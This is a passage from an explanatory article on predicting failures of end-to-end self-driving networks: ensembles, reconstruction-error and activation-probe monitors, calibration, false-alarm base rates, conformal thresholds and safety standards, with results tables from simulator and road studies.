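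Disagreement among several networks is another possible warning sign. Developers train copies of one design from different random starts and compare their outputs. For example, five copies might command curvatures of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 (in units of 0.0001 per metre) on a clear road, and −2, 1, 4, 8 and 9 in snow. The average command is 4 both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 4.1. Developers can also measure disagreement without training several copies, by running one network repeatedly on the same image with a random selection of neurons switched off each time (dropout). Copies trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and their outputs then agree even though they are wrong.

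The remaining candidates measure how unusual an image, or the network's response to it, is. An autoencoder trained on images from normal drives tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so its reconstruction error can be used as an alarm score. Researchers can also fit a probability distribution to the driving network's activations during training and measure how improbable its current activations are, or look for unusual changes in its heat maps.

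### When a confidence value is calibrated

A network's confidence values are calibrated if they match how often it is right. When a calibrated network outputs 90 per cent confidence, it is right nine times out of ten. If its errors are normally distributed, 68 per cent of them should fall within one predicted standard deviation.

Calibration can fail in unfamiliar conditions because the network learned to predict the spread from its training data. Suppose that on dry roads the network predicts a spread of 0.2 m, and its errors do have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. In snow the standard deviation grows to 0.6 m, but the network still predicts 0.2 m, so only 26 per cent of errors fall within the predicted spread. An engineer could triple the predicted spread, but would first need data from snowy roads to discover the problem. comma.ai does not seem to have published how well openpilot's spreads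 and probabilities are calibrated.

A calibrated risk estimate can also be useless as a warning. If 1 in 100,000 ten-second windows precedes a failure, a monitor that always reports a risk of 1 in 100,000 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish dangerous windows from safe ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every failure scores higher than every safe case.

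### Three monitors in one simulator

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) reported that a steering network's uncertainty changed significantly up to five seconds before simulated crashes.

SelfOracle, the monitor in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), scores each camera image by its reconstruction error. Its developers fitted a probability distribution to the errors from normal drives and used it to set a threshold with an acceptable expected false-alarm rate, much as an engineer does with a residual. They tested it with three driving networks on closed tracks in the Udacity simulator, to which they added rain, snow, fog and darkness.

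With the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, the best version of SelfOracle caught 77 per cent of 526 failures at least four seconds ahead. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6 per cent in normal conditions, close to the target, but 11.9 per cent in the changed conditions it is meant to detect. Earlier predictions were almost as good as later ones, probably in part because the simulated weather got worse gradually, so SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than an approaching failure.

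A monitor that uses only the image also has difficulty predicting the failures of a faulty network on a sunny road. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore calculated a gradient heat map for each frame and scored the change from one map to the next. On networks with faults deliberately introduced in training, this caught every failure three seconds ahead, compared with 54 per cent for SelfOracle. Across all tests it caught 98 per cent of failures, but only 44 per cent of its alarms were correct.

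*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both monitors with ensembles and dropout on 265 failures in the same simulator, at about 30 mph.

| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead | Share of alarms correct, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 10 networks | 100% | 88% | 77% |
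| 5 networks | 100% | 84% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% |

Five small networks took only 2.5 ms per image, so computation time doesn't necessarily rule out an ensemble. But five copies of a network the size of Cinque would need five times the computation in the car.

ThirdEye did much worse in Grewal and colleagues' study than in its own. One difference is that Grewal and colleagues measured the warning time from each drive's frame rate, whereas the earlier study used a fixed number of frames. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers define a timely alarm. The ensembles' results have two weaknesses. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on a few sunny drives. They also took the failures from an existing dataset, so the newly trained ensembles were apparently tested on images from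 other networks' drives.

### Learning from the network's own failures

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained one to predict where a camera-based driving model would depart from what the human driver did.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained linear probes on the activations of three driving networks. The probes compute one risk score from the activations that represent other road users, the car's own plan and the map. Each network drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes, and the probes learned to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route. For comparison, they used a second score based on how much the network's recent plans and commands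 had changed. They set the alarm threshold for each score so that at most 5 per cent of safe frames caused a false alarm.

| Network | Caught by probe | Average warning | Caught by changes in plan | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

The averages include each missed failure as zero seconds of warning. For the failures the probes caught, the average warning was about 1.4 to 1.7 s.

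How much warning a car needs depends on its speed. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v and braking at a needs a warning of v/(2a) plus any delay. With braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 s, this is 1.2 s at 15 m/s and 2.2 s at 30 m/s. An average warning of 1.4 s would therefore be enough in town but too late on a motorway. The near-collision signal that Jeon and colleagues found only in the last second would be too late at either speed.

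The thresholds in the table were set using the test data, which a developer would not have in advance. Liang and colleagues also fixed thresholds beforehand and tried them on new routes. The probes then caught 50 to 72 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 2.7 to 6.4 per cent of safe frames. These results are reasonably stable, although the new routes were in the same simulator, CARLA. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent amounts to three minutes of false alarms in every hour of safe driving.

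Most of the information that helped predict failure in DriveTransformer came from its representation of its own plan. Deleting that representation cut the share of failures caught on new routes from 68 to 41 per cent, whereas deleting the map representation made almost no difference. A monitor may therefore not need the activations, since the network already outputs its planned path.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether VAD signals that it is about to fail, using recorded drives, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They trained one monitor on VAD's activations, another on the car's state, route command and planned path, and a third on all of these inputs. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

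| What counts as a failure | Activations | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Adding the activations never clearly improved the predictions. The last two rows are the fairer test because the monitor without activations had no information about the boundary or other road users. Unusual image activations in VAD were almost no help in predicting a large path error or a collision, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53.

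Advani and colleagues also found that a monitor can score well just by detecting turns, where large direction errors are common. A monitor that received only the route command scored 0.795 at predicting when the path's final direction would be wrong by more than 10°. Among sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

The two studies are compatible. Liang and colleagues show that activations can give a warning in closed loop, but they compared activations with methods that were not trained on failures. A monitor trained on the same failures, but using the car's state and planned path instead of activations, would show how much the activations add.

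### Tests on real cars

Evidence from real cars mostly concerns disengagements, when the system gives up control or the driver takes it. *Arguing Machines* (2017) compared the steering of Tesla's first Autopilot with that of a separate end-to-end network. The method predicted 90.4 per cent of the disengagements that human reviewers had labelled tricky.

*Introspective failure prediction for autonomous driving* used 14 hours of automated driving by BMW cars and treated the car as a black box. One model detected difficult scenes, such as crowded junctions, in the camera images several seconds ahead. Another used the car's motion data to detect sudden braking or swerving, which appears only just before a failure. Averaging the two models' outputs predicted failures seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 85 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Later, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues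 (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, looked for warning patterns in the sequence of paths a car plans, also without access to its activations.

Seven seconds is enough for a driver to look up and take the wheel. But a monitor that gives a false alarm in one of every five uneventful moments would interrupt drivers so often that they would probably learn to ignore it.

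### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Because failures are rare, even a much better monitor would give mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100,000 ten-second windows precedes a failure, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe windows. In 100,000 windows, or about 278 hours of driving, it would give about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. There would be about 1,100 false alarms for each true one, and a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

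If p is the share of windows that precede a failure, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms per true one is

f(1 − p) / (d·p)

Raising d from 90 to 100 per cent only lowers the number of false alarms per true alarm from 1,100 to 1,000. To bring it down to one, f would have to fall to 0.0009 per cent.

The invented rate is not extreme. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) ran an early version of openpilot in simulated traffic and counted a failure when the car came within 0.1 s of a collision. This happened in about 1 of 10,000 ten-second runs, or once in 1,250 miles. At that rate, the same monitor would give 111 false alarms for every true one, and this ratio would rise as the driving improved.

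Published precision figures understate the problem of false alarms because the tests contain so many failures. In SelfOracle's tests with changed conditions, about 1 window in 17 preceded a failure, and 28 per cent of alarms were correct. If only 1 window in 100,000 preceded a failure, the same detection rate and the false-alarm rate from normal conditions would give about 6,000 false alarms for each correct one.

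How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does in response. Saving a recording for engineers does almost no harm, and slowing slightly does little, but an emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. *Centaur* (2025) measured uncertainty by how widely a trajectory scorer's ratings were spread over groups of candidate paths. This measure flagged 62.8 per cent of the scenes in which the chosen path scored zero on a NAVSIM-style driving score. Even a milder response, replacing flagged paths with a cautious fallback, lowered the average driving score, and monitors that identified more failures lowered it further. Part of the difficulty is that uncertainty can also be high when an obstacle can be passed safely on either side, because the scorer may divide its ratings between the two options.

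### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest alarm score from each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

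The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs. An unlucky set of 19 may contain only low scores. In about 1 set in 20, the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 14.6 per cent, because (1 − 0.146)¹⁹ is about 0.05. More runs reduce this variation. A stricter limit also requires more runs, since a guarantee of one false alarm in 100,000 windows needs at least 99,999 safe windows for calibration.

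The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. Driving breaks this assumption. Consecutive windows from one drive resemble each other far more than windows from different drives, so 99,999 windows from a few long trips do not meet the requirement. The first snow of the winter, a new city or a new release of the network also changes the distribution of the scores. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot models, states that its guarantee holds only approximately on tasks absent from the calibration data.

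The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms. A developer could instead calibrate on failed drives and guarantee a detection rate, but this would require many failures, and the guarantee would hold only if the next failure came from the same source as the earlier ones.

### Monitors as safety evidence

ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a scene is unlike the network's training data. According to Stocco and colleagues, the monitor in a highly automated car checks for such weaknesses during operation so that the system can hand over control when conditions become unsafe.

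The standard is hard to apply to networks. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connected Dependability Cage* that it depends on complete specifications of what the system must do, and nobody can specify pixel by pixel what counts as a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI in road vehicles directly. It calls for developers to provide an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and includes measures that continue during operation, such as monitoring.

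In such an argument, a monitor is one more component that can fail. Its developer needs to show with evidence how many failures it catches, how early it catches them, how often it is wrong and in which conditions, and that the car responds safely to an alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore describe their score as a warning and say that safety certification requires separate validation.

Aslam and colleagues designed a system that responds when its monitors detect a problem. One monitor compares the results of several different perception networks processing the same scene and excludes any network that deviates too far from the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a program that groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This program is cruder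 than the networks, but it doesn't rely on training data. The car can also make an emergency stop or call a remote operator, and it records the event for later development.

The fallback has to be independent because a shared weakness can disable both systems at once. Suppose a network fails in 1 of 100,000 windows and its fallback fails in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both systems fail together in 1 of 100 million windows. But if half of the network's failures come from a dazzled camera that the fallback also uses, both fail in about 1 of 200,000. Monitors that read the network's activations share its camera and encoder, so they can't detect an obstacle that leaves no trace in the encoder's output.

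A fallback that runs all the time, like the rule-based system that stopped Motional's car for the cyclist, can act without a warning that the network is about to fail.
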